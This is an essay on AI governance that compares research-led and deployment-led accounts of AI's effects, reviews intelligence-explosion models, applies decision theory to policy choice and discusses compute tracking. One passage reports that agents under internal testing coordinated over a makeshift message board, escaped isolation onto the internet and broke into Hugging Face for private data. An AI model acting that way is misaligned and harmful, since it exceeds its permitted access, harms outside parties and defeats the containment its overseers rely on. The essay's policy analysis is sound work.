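# AI governance when transformation may be led by research labs or by wide deployment

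## Two accounts of where AI's effects will come from

AI governance is the set of laws, standards and company rules that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Most of the current debate is about general-purpose models, which write software, answer medical questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. The few companies that train the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are called frontier developers. They all depend on compute, the chips and processing time used to train models, run experiments and serve users.

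Nearly everyone in the debate expects AI to change the economy a great deal, but they disagree about where the change will start. On the research-led account, the largest effects will start inside a handful of frontier developers, once AI does enough of the work of AI research to speed up its own improvement. The most important events would then happen inside those companies, possibly before the public sees anything. On the deployment-led account, the largest effects will come from the use of AI in thousands of ordinary workplaces, such as offices, hospitals, factories and government departments, over a few years or several decades. Many of these workplaces already have a regulator.

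### How AI research could speed itself up

AI research automation is the use of AI to improve AI, from writing code to choosing which experiments to run. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe what could follow as a loop. AI systems take on research and development (R&D) tasks, which has much the same effect as hiring more researchers. The larger workforce produces better and cheaper models. The company then uses those models in its own research, where they do more of the tasks and do them faster, so the next generation arrives sooner. Using a model inside the company that made it, often before or without public release, is called internal deployment. The early part of the loop already exists. Anthropic reported that by August 2026 its models completed 26% of its R&D work with only high-level human supervision.

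Better chips would also contribute to the loop, but they usually depend on years of manufacturing and construction, while a better model can be used for research almost at once. Most of the literature therefore concentrates on software. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, treats the software loop as the classic case of the three it describes.

The account is persuasive largely because of how many researchers AI could add. A frontier developer employs thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI systems matched expert researchers at roughly today's running costs, the compute that one developer already has could run the equivalent of at least millions of researchers.

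More researchers do not guarantee faster progress, because people find the easy ideas first. Economists measure the balance between a growing workforce and harder ideas with the returns to research effort, or r, which is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort to date doubles once. If AI does all the research, progress accelerates when r is above 1, because each doubling of effort produces more than enough extra AI labour for the next doubling, and slows when r is below 1. Chan and colleagues take central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from historical data and calculate that, if r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed research, AI progress would run ten times faster within about a year and a half. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, are more cautious about how far it would go. They estimate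 about a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into the same period.

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Will MacAskill and a co-author, offers an explanation of how better AI would then change the world. They estimate that AI's potential research effort grows about 25-fold a year, while that of human researchers grows roughly 4%, so total research effort would grow much faster once AI's contribution matched the human one. They expect a century's worth of technological progress in under a decade, with mathematics and computer science speeding up far more than drug development, where experiments are slow and expensive.

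### What could stop the loop

Suppose AI does nine tenths of research tasks for almost nothing. The remaining tenth still takes people as long as before, so it limits the pace of research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models this problem. In the model, capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much research a unit of compute yields on those tasks. Both have to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, the human tasks still limit the pace. Improving only capability spreads the same chips over more tasks without adding AI workers.

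Tadepalli then fits the model to recent data. The loop needs a return above 1. The return for capability is 3.45, but the return for efficiency is only 1.07, because efficiency has grown at about 0.92 a year (in logarithmic terms) while research staff have grown at 0.86. When he draws the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, 49% of the draws produce runaway progress, though he warns that this is not a probability. The model also includes only the compute that runs AI researchers, not the compute for experiments and training, so the 49% result is not enough to settle critics' main objection.

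That objection is about experiments, since researchers test ideas by training models, which takes chips. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson, who defends the possibility of a software explosion, ranks this among the strongest objections to it. The objection's strength depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Extra thinking can make up for missing experiments if the elasticity is above 1, but only up to a limit if it is below 1.

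Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this elasticity directly from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of compute and staff between 2014 and 2024 as chips became cheaper relative to salaries. Their simpler model gave 2.58, which is high enough to allow an intelligence explosion. When they accounted for experiments needing more compute as the leading models grow, they got -0.10, statistically the same as zero. At zero, extra researchers without extra experiments achieve nothing. It's hard to rely on either estimate, because the study has only 27 data points and assumes that research compute was one third of training compute at every company in every year. It would help to know whether small experiments reliably predict what works in very large models, but there is little evidence on this.

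Data and time could also limit AI progress. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. In mathematics and coding, models now learn largely from their own attempts because a computer can check the answers, but it is less clear how well that works in biology. Large training runs can take three months or more, however skilled the researchers are.

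Even a real acceleration might be short. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note that AI will help with some parts of model-building more than others, and that some parts have low ceilings. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, can run at most twice as fast on that chip. They therefore expect growth spurts. They also roughly estimate the present strength of the whole loop, in which AI speeds up AI research. The loop would sustain itself if a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that merges many AI benchmarks, raised research productivity by at least 15%. Since coding agents arrived, the figure has been about 9%, and it has been rising. The loop is probably not yet self-sustaining, but the gap is too small and the estimate too rough to be very reassuring.

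### Fast automation across the economy

The deployment-led account has a fast version and a slow one, which have less in common than the label suggests. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett present the fast version in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, published by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI.

Erdil and Barnett begin with growth accounting. Labour productivity in the United States, the value that an hour of work produces, has grown by about 1.9% a year since 1988. Private R&D accounts for about 0.2 percentage points of that, and public R&D brings the total to about 0.4 points, or roughly 20% of the growth. About half of the growth came from capital deepening (more and better equipment per worker), and much of the rest came from sources such as better management and learning on the job. The country also spends about 20 times as much on all labour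 as on R&D labour. Erdil and Barnett conclude that an AI able to do any job would create most of its value outside research, though they accept that automating R&D alone would add at least a few percentage points to annual growth.

For the software loop, they had no good estimate of the elasticity between research effort and experiments, so they borrowed the figure of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. At 0.7, they argue, a software-only explosion would stall before efficiency had improved tenfold. Under the standard formula, if a lab that spends half its research budget on compute gained unlimited researchers but no more chips, its effective research effort would rise at most about fivefold. If compute were two thirds of the budget, the limit would be about 2.6-fold. New ideas would also keep getting harder to find.

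Their remaining argument is that research jobs involve much more than reasoning, so by the time AI can do the whole job, it will be able to do most other jobs too. Of 14 tasks on a standard list for medical scientists, they judged that only 6 need abstract reasoning alone. They therefore expect several disruptive and very visible waves of job automation before any explosion in science, and eventually economic growth perhaps ten times as fast as today's.

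Of the three arguments, the one about order is the weakest when applied to AI research. Unlike medical scientists, who handle tissue samples, AI researchers mostly work on computers. Chan and colleagues think AI R&D may well be automated before most other work, because it is digital, has many clear measures of success and is the one field in which AI companies have unmatched data and expertise. Erdil and Barnett also cited the fact that automating much of the programming in research had not sped it up dramatically. They wrote when GPT-4.5 was current, and AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them, so that observation is weaker evidence than it was.

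The elasticity of 0.7 is easier to defend, but only as a placeholder. Erdil and Barnett call the evidence low in quality and do not rule out an elasticity of 1 or more. Tadepalli uses a lower value, 0.61, and his baseline still produces an explosion because AI keeps taking over tasks that only humans could do. But his 0.61 describes how research tasks combine with one another. AI can take over a human's task but cannot remove an experiment's need for chips, though it may learn to get more out of small experiments. I think the growth accounting is sound, the fizzle is plausible but unproven, and the order is doubtful for AI research in particular.

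### Slow diffusion over decades

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, hold the slow view. They compare AI to electricity and expect it to have profound effects, but they argue that a long series of steps lies between a more capable model and a changed society, and that better models do little to shorten the later steps.

Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, illustrates the chain with software. A language model is a new capability, and a code editor built on it is a product. Early adoption is people using the editor to make simple apps, and adaptation is software becoming extremely personalised. Each step has its own speed limit. A company can build a product quickly, but users take time to learn it, and the last step often requires organisations or laws to change. Air traffic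 control, for example, still runs on mid-20th-century technology, despite enormous and obvious drawbacks.

Safety concerns slow adoption further in high-stakes fields. Narayanan and Kapoor cite, for example, a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its maker's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. They also found that most of about 50 uses of prediction in decisions about people, such as criminal risk and insurance, still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. They give self-improvement little space because these limits lie outside the AI system, so a system that improved its own design would still face them.

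Some theory supports the same conclusion. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) presents a model in which automating a task depends on having data about it. Automation then advances roughly with the logarithm of time. For example, if one slice of tasks takes until year 10, the next slice of the same size takes until year 100. Data from one task can help automate others, but this mostly gives automation a one-time boost.

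*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the best-known reply, comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario. It argues that Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious adopters, when the most aggressive ones set the pace. Hospitals may buy software slowly, but one survey found that 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without asking the hospital. Narayanan and Kapoor's own figures support a slower account, since 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, yet it was used in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Both findings can be true because people start using chatbots quickly, while organisations are slow to reorganise around them.

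The AI Futures Project's more important reply is that it cares mainly about adoption by AI companies, government and the military. The companies are lightly regulated, know the tools better than anyone and already use their newest models internally. A reader who accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about hospitals still has little reason to expect decades of delay at those companies.

### Cases that mix the two accounts

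*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) reports on a workshop of AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts, where one of the main disagreements was whether an AI that is excellent at AI research might be mediocre at everything else. Some participants thought it obvious that such a system would be good at most things. Others expected it to stall for lack of "last-mile" data, the real-world records particular to each job. AI companies have plenty of data about AI research but much less about, say, farming, which is partly why OpenAI sends engineers to work with John Deere and directly with farmers on pesticide advice. The outcome depends on how much data a system needs to learn a new task and how much a field relies on trial and error that nobody can simulate.

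Cunningham and colleagues build this into their model by separating narrow abilities, which improve algorithms, from broad abilities, which raise economic output. The loop needs only the narrow kind, so companies could have runaway progress in AI research while the rest of the economy changed little, and the lag would give governments time to respond. I would not count on that lag in every field, because the narrow abilities probably include any work a computer can easily check, such as mathematics and much of coding. Chan and colleagues also name cyber operations as a field where superhuman systems could come early.

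The influence also runs the other way, because revenue from deployment buys the chips and data that make better models. Cunningham and colleagues note that this does not require the whole economy to grow, since one company's sales are enough, and they consider it self-evident that it is already happening. Erdil and Barnett's ceiling assumes a fixed stock of chips, so sales can raise it, but only as fast as chip factories and power supplies can expand.

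### Where value arises and where danger arises

Where AI will create economic value is a separate question from where danger and the big decisions will arise, though people often conflate the two. Nuclear weapons, for example, are dangerous but add almost nothing to labour productivity. Epoch AI's numbers are about value. A finance ministry can learn a good deal from them about where to expect revenue and lost jobs, but they are little help in judging whether a system inside a laboratory is safe or who controls it.

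Chan and colleagues see several dangers in the research process itself. New threats could arrive faster than defences against them. A virus, for example, spreads by itself, but somebody has to manufacture and deliver a vaccine. Staff who no longer do the research could lose the ability to spot problems in it. A company or state that suddenly gains a lead could escape the institutions that normally check it.

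AI has already posed a danger, on a small scale, without being put on the market. Chan and colleagues describe an incident, disclosed by OpenAI in July 2026, that occurred while the company was testing roughly 1,200 of its own agents on cyber tasks, each supposedly in isolation. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorisation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information. The incident fits poorly with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that risks arise when someone deploys AI, unless internal testing counts as deployment. But the break-in also required a vulnerable outside system, and their emphasis on defences outside the AI system addresses that part of the problem.

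Epoch AI's argument bears indirectly on AI's dangers and on who makes decisions about it. If waves of job losses come first, voters and ministers will be paying close attention by the time any laboratory nears an intelligence explosion. But that depends on the claim about the order of events, which is the doubtful part of the argument. If AI research is among the first jobs to be automated, they may get no such warning. Toner and colleagues call this result strategic surprise, in which AI progress speeds up hugely in secret and has few visible effects until the resulting systems start operating outside the laboratory. In that case a few executives would decide when to train the next model and how widely to use it internally. On the deployment-led account, most of the important choices fall to hospital boards, employers, banks and the officials who supervise them.

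### Who governs what today

Frontier developers face limited transparency rules, chiefly California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Deployers, the organisations that put AI to use, answer mostly to the regulators of their own sector. In the United States, for example, the Food and Drug Administration oversees medical devices. The EU AI Act adds strict requirements for high-risk uses. Chip suppliers are subject to export controls, which Toner and colleagues see as a way for the United States and its allies to slow rivals' research automation.

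Existing rules do not fully cover internal deployment. Chan and colleagues find that the mandatory reporting rules either do not adequately cover companies' use of AI in their own research or do not specify what to report. Toner and colleagues think the EU AI Act may not apply at all to a model that a company uses only internally and only outside the EU.

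## How to judge a policy when either account may be true

A government that wants to close those gaps has to choose before it knows which account is right, because passing a law often takes years and, on the research-led account, the most important changes could happen within a single year. It also can't realistically do everything at once, because the few officials who understand frontier models would have to both write rules for the laboratories and advise the hospital regulators. Decision theory, the study of how to make choices, offers several rules for problems like this, but they sometimes lead to different policies.

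### Expected value and break-even probabilities

Suppose a government can fund only one of three policies. Lab oversight puts inspectors inside frontier developers. Sectoral rules tighten the law on particular uses of AI, such as medicine, hiring and finance. Shared monitoring capacity pays for public experts who test models and track how fast AI is improving and spreading, which helps somewhat under either account. The payoffs below are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. A payoff of zero means the policy is no better than doing nothing, and the other values have no fixed meaning.

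| Policy | Payoff if research-led | Payoff if deployment-led | Regret if research-led | Regret if deployment-led | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab oversight | 10 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Sectoral rules | 1 | 8 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Shared monitoring capacity | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The expected value of a policy is the average of its payoffs, weighted by how likely each case is. If p is the probability of the research-led account, lab oversight has an expected value of 10p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 9p, sectoral rules 8 − 7p, and monitoring 5 + p. Sectoral rules have the highest expected value when p is below 0.375, monitoring when p is between 0.375 and 0.5, and lab oversight when p is above 0.5.

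Break-even points can make arguments about AI's future easier to settle, because people only have to agree on whether p is above or below the break-even point. Two ministers who put p at 0.05 and 0.3 disagree sharply about AI, but both should choose sectoral rules. Ministers who put p at 0.48 and 0.52 almost agree but should choose differently, though either would lose only 0.16 of a point by accepting the other's choice.

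If one policy were best under both accounts, p would not matter. The statistician Leonard Savage called this the sure-thing principle, and he regretted how seldom people can use it to make a real decision. None of the three policies here is best under both accounts.

### Regret and hedging

Calculating a policy's expected value requires a figure for p, and nobody has a reliable way to estimate one. A government can avoid needing p by comparing policies on regret, which is the gap between what a policy achieves and what the best policy would have achieved under the account that turns out to be true. A cautious government could work out each policy's maximum regret and choose the policy with the smallest. Here it would choose monitoring, which has a maximum regret of 4, compared with 7 for lab oversight and 9 for sectoral rules.

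Ignoring p is also the weakness of this rule. A government that was 95% sure of the research-led account would still choose monitoring, giving up 3.6 points of expected value to protect against a case it thought very unlikely.

Spreading money across policies, which is what people often mean by hedging, can be a poor hedge. If half the money buys half the benefit, an even split between lab oversight and sectoral rules gives a benefit of 5.5 in the research-led case and 4.5 in the deployment-led case. Spending all of it on monitoring gives 6 and 5, so it is better in both.

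Some mixtures do help. Putting seven eighths of the budget into monitoring and one eighth into lab oversight gives 6.5 and 4.5, which cuts the maximum regret from 4 to 3.5. But no mixture can have a higher expected value than the best single policy, because a mixture's expected value is an average of its parts. Mixing makes sense for a government that worries about its worst mistake, or where the first million spent on a policy does more good than the tenth.

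### What better information is worth

The value of information is how much better a choice would turn out, on average, if the government learned something before making it. When p = 0.4, monitoring is the best choice without further information, with an expected value of 5.4. If the government could first find out which account is true, it would choose lab oversight in the research-led case and sectoral rules in the other, for an average of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 8 = 8.8. Knowing the truth would therefore add 3.4 points, more than half of monitoring's expected value.

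Real evidence is never that good. An indicator that points to the right account four times in five, whichever account is true, would be worth 1.84 points. One that is right three times in five would be worth only 0.28. If this weaker indicator pointed to the deployment-led account, the government would switch to sectoral rules but expect to gain only about half a point. If it pointed to the research-led account, lab oversight would only match monitoring. Evidence is worth nothing if it would not change the decision or if it comes too late to act on.

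Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reject the argument that forecasting is pointless if governments mean to hedge anyway. Their review of AI forecasting for RAND, an American policy research organisation, is titled *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. They have little faith in predictions of particular dates, but they think better indicators would show governments when to revisit policies that depend on a fast or slow timeline. This is a reason to think the example undervalues monitoring, unless its figures of 6 and 5 already include the better decisions that monitoring would make possible.

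### Testing a policy against many futures

Two cases and one probability are enough to explain the rules, but real policy involves dozens of unknowns. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025) uses the term deep uncertainty for situations where the people involved do not know, or cannot agree on, how actions, consequences and probabilities are related. RAND researchers developed robust decision making for these situations. Its aim, according to Lempert's *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (2025), is to make better decisions without requiring better predictions.

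Analysts using the method first agree with stakeholders on the goals, the available actions and the main unknowns. They then run each candidate policy through hundreds or thousands of simulated futures and look for the conditions that separate the futures where it works from those where it fails. They redesign the policy to address its weak points and test it again. The new version usually includes signs to watch for and steps to take if they appear.

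In an early application, RAND researchers compared ways of cutting greenhouse gas emissions. They built a model with thirty uncertain inputs, including how quickly new technology gets cheaper and how much damage climate change does. They chose 1,611 combinations of inputs that could all reproduce the previous fifty years of economic history, and tested four strategies on each: no action, a carbon tax, subsidies for clean technology, and the tax and subsidies together.

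Doing nothing and subsidies alone consistently performed worse than the other policies. The tax alone was best if clean technology spread easily and climate damage was small, and the combination was best otherwise. The combination was robust because it lost only a little when it wasn't the best choice, while the tax alone lost a lot. As a last check, the researchers ran a computer search for futures that would overturn the result and found none.

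The two-account example has the same structure, but it varies only p, from 0 to 1, instead of thirty inputs. Even here, which policy is most robust depends on the definition of "robust". If it means keeping regret at 4 or below in as many futures as possible, monitoring ranks first, because it does so in both futures and each rival does so in only one. If it means being the single best policy in as many futures as possible, monitoring ranks last, because it is best in neither.

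Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, proposes applying the method to frontier AI. Mengesha argues that when a policy is built on a single forecast, the parties either never agree on the forecast and do nothing, or agree on one and have no plan when it fails. The argument is sound, but the climate researchers had fifty years of data that ruled out many futures, and there is no such record of AI systems automating AI research. People looking for robust AI policies have so far relied on discussion and judgement, and none of the three exercises below runs a simulation.

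### An agreement between two opposed camps

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, sets out what two groups who expect very different futures agree on. Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project expect AI to transform the world soon after it automates AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor expect its effects to be more like those of electricity or the internet. The essay grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025, where Larsen, Kapoor and the AI security researcher Nicholas Carlini looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and, to their surprise, found none. Carlini wrote a first draft from his conversations with the others, and they all rewrote it until it matched their views.

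Six of its eleven points concern policy. The two camps agree that alignment, the problem of training AI to behave as people intend, is unsolved, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They also agree that no current AI should control critical systems, such as nuclear weapons or data centres, on its own. They want developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to examine models during and after training, and governments to hire people who can follow the technology. Both think the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, and that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous enough for governments to look out for one.

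Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that an intelligence explosion will happen, but they accept that secrecy would be dangerous if they were wrong and that openness has value even if they are right. The two camps disagree about how likely an explosion is but agree about the value of openness, so they can support the same policy without first settling the forecast.

However, the agreement is narrower than it looks. All the authors thought AI that matches top humans at virtually everything would probably not arrive before 2029, so they were partly choosing policies for the few years on which their forecasts agreed. They made that forecast before the 2026 figures on how much research Anthropic's models now do. They still disagree about later years. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland think alignment is essential because other ways of controlling AI will fail as systems become increasingly superhuman, while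 Narayanan and Kapoor put more weight on those other controls. No one in the group scored any measure or asked what it would displace.

### Twenty options and five scenarios

*AI Preparedness*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), tests policies for Europe against five scenarios CFG had written earlier. In Plateau, progress slows and AI spreads widely. In Big AI, a few firms dominate. Arms Race centres on rivalry between the United States and China. The Diplomacy scenario follows a serious incident or credible evidence of catastrophic risk. In Takeoff, the research-led case, AI fully automates its own R&D.

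The staff began with more than forty options, mostly from their own and partners' earlier work. Seven of them independently scored each option from 1 to 3 for urgency, political feasibility and difficulty. To assess robustness, they noted the scenarios in which an option would be especially valuable and those in which it might backfire. Each evaluator also gave an overall level of confidence and picked ten favourites. CFG kept twenty options, giving extra weight to confidence and top-ten votes, and flagged an option as potentially controversial if three or more evaluators saw a serious downside in some scenario.

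The notes on individual options are more informative than the label "robust". For example, partnerships with countries such as Japan and Canada are essential in Arms Race but only moderately valuable in Takeoff, where events would outpace diplomacy. Unified European capital markets are critical in Big AI and less urgent in Plateau. Readers with a view on which scenario is likely can use these notes to re-rank the list.

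The ratings are less solid. CFG calls six options very urgent, but its opening summary and its conclusion name different sets of six. Both include capital markets, computing infrastructure, cyber defence and safety research. The summary adds hiring AI experts and making models harder to misuse, while the conclusion adds semiconductors and simpler digital regulation. CFG also warns governments not to pick single items from the list, because the options depend on one another. But its evaluators rated each option separately, and CFG concedes that the method does not capture those dependencies.

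The largest bias comes from the rule for including policies. CFG wanted options that help in several futures, and it says its list may omit important measures that are highly scenario-specific. A policy like lab oversight in the example, worth 10 in one case and 1 in the other, would probably be left off such a list, even if it were the best choice for anyone who thought the research-led account more likely than not.

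### Five criteria and 23 measures

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, approached the problem from the research-led side. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. IFP examined their reasons and found empirical support for the claim that companies are moving quickly towards full automation of AI research. It concluded that the case for serious risk, and for pacing as the answer, rests more on qualitative argument, but it still recommended preparing.

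IFP then set five criteria for what to do in the near term. A measure should:

- target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its risks prove unlikely
- avoid putting cautious companies and countries at a systematic disadvantage
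- avoid creating a regulator that people are likely to misuse.

IFP proposes 23 measures in seven areas and argues for each. It says the measures meet the criteria but does not score them individually, so readers cannot tell which clearly meet them and which barely do.

The third criterion is a regret test that limits only what a government loses by preparing for a research-led future that never comes. It does not compare a measure with the best alternative for a deployment-led future. In the example, monitoring would pass easily because it is worth 5 in the deployment-led case, even though sectoral rules would have been worth 8.

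IFP's idea of pacing avoids part of this problem because it is conditional. Experts would decide in advance which kinds of automated research are too dangerous. The government would encourage a company to move chips and staff into safety research or into spreading existing AI only if the company began research of those kinds. If no company did, the main burden would be the planning.

Seven of the 23 measures aim to extend America's lead over China, partly because IFP thinks a longer lead would give more time to manage the risks. Whether those measures are robust depends on who is choosing, since Beijing would assign them very different payoffs and Brussels might too. Two of the seven would also make it easier to build power supplies and data centres. That is useful if AI's value comes from wide deployment, but on the research-led account it also provides more compute for the research loop.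 IFP responds that a comfortable lead would let American companies shift compute to safety work, which is a prediction about how competing companies would behave.

Despite their differences, all three exercises recommend technical expertise inside government. Sarma and colleagues also list it among the investments worth making whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. This agreement is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than four independent findings would be, because the groups read and cite much of the same work.

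### Payoffs that are guesses

The worked example is less decisive than it looks. If both of monitoring's payoffs fell by slightly more than half a point, it would not have the highest expected value at any value of p. But it would keep its advantage on maximum regret until both payoffs had fallen by 3 points. So the case for monitoring as a hedge depends heavily on which rule a government uses, and anyone who recommends a hedge should say which rule they have in mind.

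A single payoff also hides a choice about values. It combines lives, economic growth, civil liberties and national power in one number, and people who agree on every fact will weigh them differently. Users of robust decision making can report several goals separately, which shows the trade-offs, but someone still has to decide which trade-offs to accept.

Policies and forecasts may also change the probability. Strict oversight of laboratories might slow the automation of AI research and so make a deployment-led future more likely. Sarma and colleagues point out that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which may speed up development. As the previous section described, both accounts can be partly true, in which case lab oversight and sectoral rules might each be quite valuable.

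### Harmless measures and lost chances

People often call a policy "no regrets" when it does no harm in any future. In decision theory, low regret is a much harder test. Suppose the government publishes a set of principles worth 2 points under either account. This is better than nothing, and both camps could happily sign the principles, but the policy's maximum regret is 8, which is worse than that of lab oversight. The main danger in looking for agreement is that the measures nobody opposes often change very little.

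Critics said the Trump administration's AI Action Plan avoided hard trade-offs. Dean Ball, who led the writing of the plan, replies in *How I Approach AI Policy*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, that a no-regrets approach is right for now because regulation is hard to undo. California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, would have written thresholds for training compute into law, and he says they were out of date before the governor vetoed it. In a September 2025 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Ball worried that early rules would lock society into addressing the wrong problem, such as rogue AI when the real danger is concentrated power, or into using the wrong tools and institutions.

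Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue, in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that a measure needs stronger justification if it acts on anticipated harms, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or relies on emergency powers instead of ordinary lawmaking. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification must be.

In the example, lock-in lowers a policy's payoff when the policy turns out to be wrong. Lab oversight that a government could easily repeal might be worth 1 in the deployment-led case, while an entrenched version might be worth −3. This is a good argument for rules that expire or that officials can revise, but a weaker one for waiting, which can also turn out to be a mistake. Ball opposed SB 1047 because he thought models could not yet reason well enough to be a near-term catastrophic risk. He changed his mind within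 a few weeks of trying OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, and about a year later he supported a successor bill, SB 53. A year's delay does little harm on the deployment-led account, but on the research-led account it could use up most of the time available.

### Planning for the worst case

Some people would drop the balancing and prepare for the shortest timeline. Sarma and colleagues set out the argument for this. If very powerful AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments are unprepared, the harm could be severe. If governments prepare and it arrives in 2050, they will only have built testing facilities and hired experts too soon, and both would still be useful.

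The argument against precaution is just as strong. Money spent on a speculative danger cannot be spent on present ones. Compliance costs favour large companies over small ones, and badly designed rules could hold back the defensive use of AI tools. These losses are spread thinly, and some cannot be counted, because nobody can list the inventions that people never pursued. The worst-case argument also sets no limit on spending, because a large enough catastrophe can justify any amount.

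They propose different rules for different areas. For dangerous capabilities, such as help with designing pathogens, they would assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared is far worse than testing too early. They would continue support for research and infrastructure whatever the forecast. For jobs and wages, governments can respond to effects they observe, provided they have already prepared, for example by setting up retraining programmes and budgeting for better unemployment insurance. This seems better than applying one value of p to everything, though it requires governments to judge in advance which harms they could reverse.

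### Who chooses the futures

The choice of scenarios can determine which policy scores best. Suppose an analyst divides the deployment-led account into four scenarios, keeps one for the research-led account, and averages the payoffs. Sectoral rules now score 6.6, monitoring 5.2 and lab oversight 2.8, whereas sectoral rules had the lowest average of the three when each account had one scenario. The analyst has no new evidence, but splitting one account into more scenarios has lowered p from a half to a fifth.

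CFG did not average its scenarios in this way, but only one of its five has AI fully automating its own research. Treating "works in four out of five scenarios" as a sign of strength would be the same mistake.

Regret has a related problem, because it depends on which policies are on the list. Suppose the example had a fourth option, a halt to frontier training, with a payoff of 14 if the research-led account is true and −3 if it is not. Its maximum regret is 11, so a government minimizing maximum regret would reject it. But the halt raises the best possible payoff in the research-led case to 14, which raises monitoring's maximum regret to 8. Lab oversight now has the lowest maximum regret, at 7, so the government switches from monitoring to lab oversight because of an option it rejects. Expected value does not have this problem. At p = 0.4, monitoring is the best choice with or without the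 halt.

The simplest protection is to let people who disagree write the scenarios and propose the options, and then to publish how the ranking changes when one scenario or option is removed.

### Limited political attention

CFG and IFP together propose 43 measures. No legislature will pass them all, and the order matters because a hedge that takes up a year of legislators' attention can crowd out a better measure. CFG's list shows why the order is hard to set, since it gives unified capital markets its highest rating for urgency and its lowest for political feasibility.

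A policy's expected value should include its chance of passing. At p = 0.4, monitoring scores only slightly higher than sectoral rules, 5.4 to 5.2. If sectoral rules were certain to pass and monitoring had a 95% chance, sectoral rules would score higher.

Robust measures may be harder to adopt than most. Mengesha argues that everyone benefits from preparedness, while the costs fall on the few who have to slow down, narrow their products or pay for idle capacity. Companies also resist committing in advance because they like to keep their options open. Uncertainty makes cooperation harder still. Mengesha notes that in experiments modelled on climate policy, cooperation collapsed when players did not know where the catastrophic threshold lay, even among those who preferred to cooperate.

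The American record supports this pessimism. In their Knight essay, Narayanan and Kapoor observed that even the measures both camps agree on, including transparency, auditing and legal protection for independent safety researchers, had produced no concrete federal action. They blame a system with too many points at which someone can block a decision. Resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, requires new laws, funding and cooperation between many agencies, while a president acting alone can restrict a company. When IFP published its 23 measures, it was still urging Congress to pass several bills on disclosure and incident reporting. By then the government had already restricted the deployment of Anthropic's Claude Mythos over its cyber capabilities. IFP thinks better cyber defences could have made the restrictions unnecessary.

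## Tracking chips, data centres and training runs

A government that pays for monitoring, as in the last section's example, has to decide what to measure. Compute is the usual starting point because chips are physical and expensive, and only a few companies make the advanced ones. Algorithms and model files are harder to track, since researchers can pass on an algorithm in conversation and a thief can copy a model's files. Analysts usually count chips in H100-equivalents, after a widely used Nvidia chip. They measure a training run in operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. The main laws refer to runs of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations, and the larger figure is a hundred trillion trillion.

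### Who holds the data

Chip sales are the easiest part to follow. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory and specialised packaging that joins the memory to the processor. Epoch AI found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's supply of both, by value, in 2025. An official with access to those four companies' order books would therefore see most new AI chips. Outsiders can estimate sales fairly closely without them. The sales database in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, updated in November 2026, draws on financial reports and company disclosures. For Nvidia, Epoch AI estimates shipments from revenue and prices, then compares the result with the company's statement that it had shipped 4 million Hopper-generation chips and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation by October 2025.

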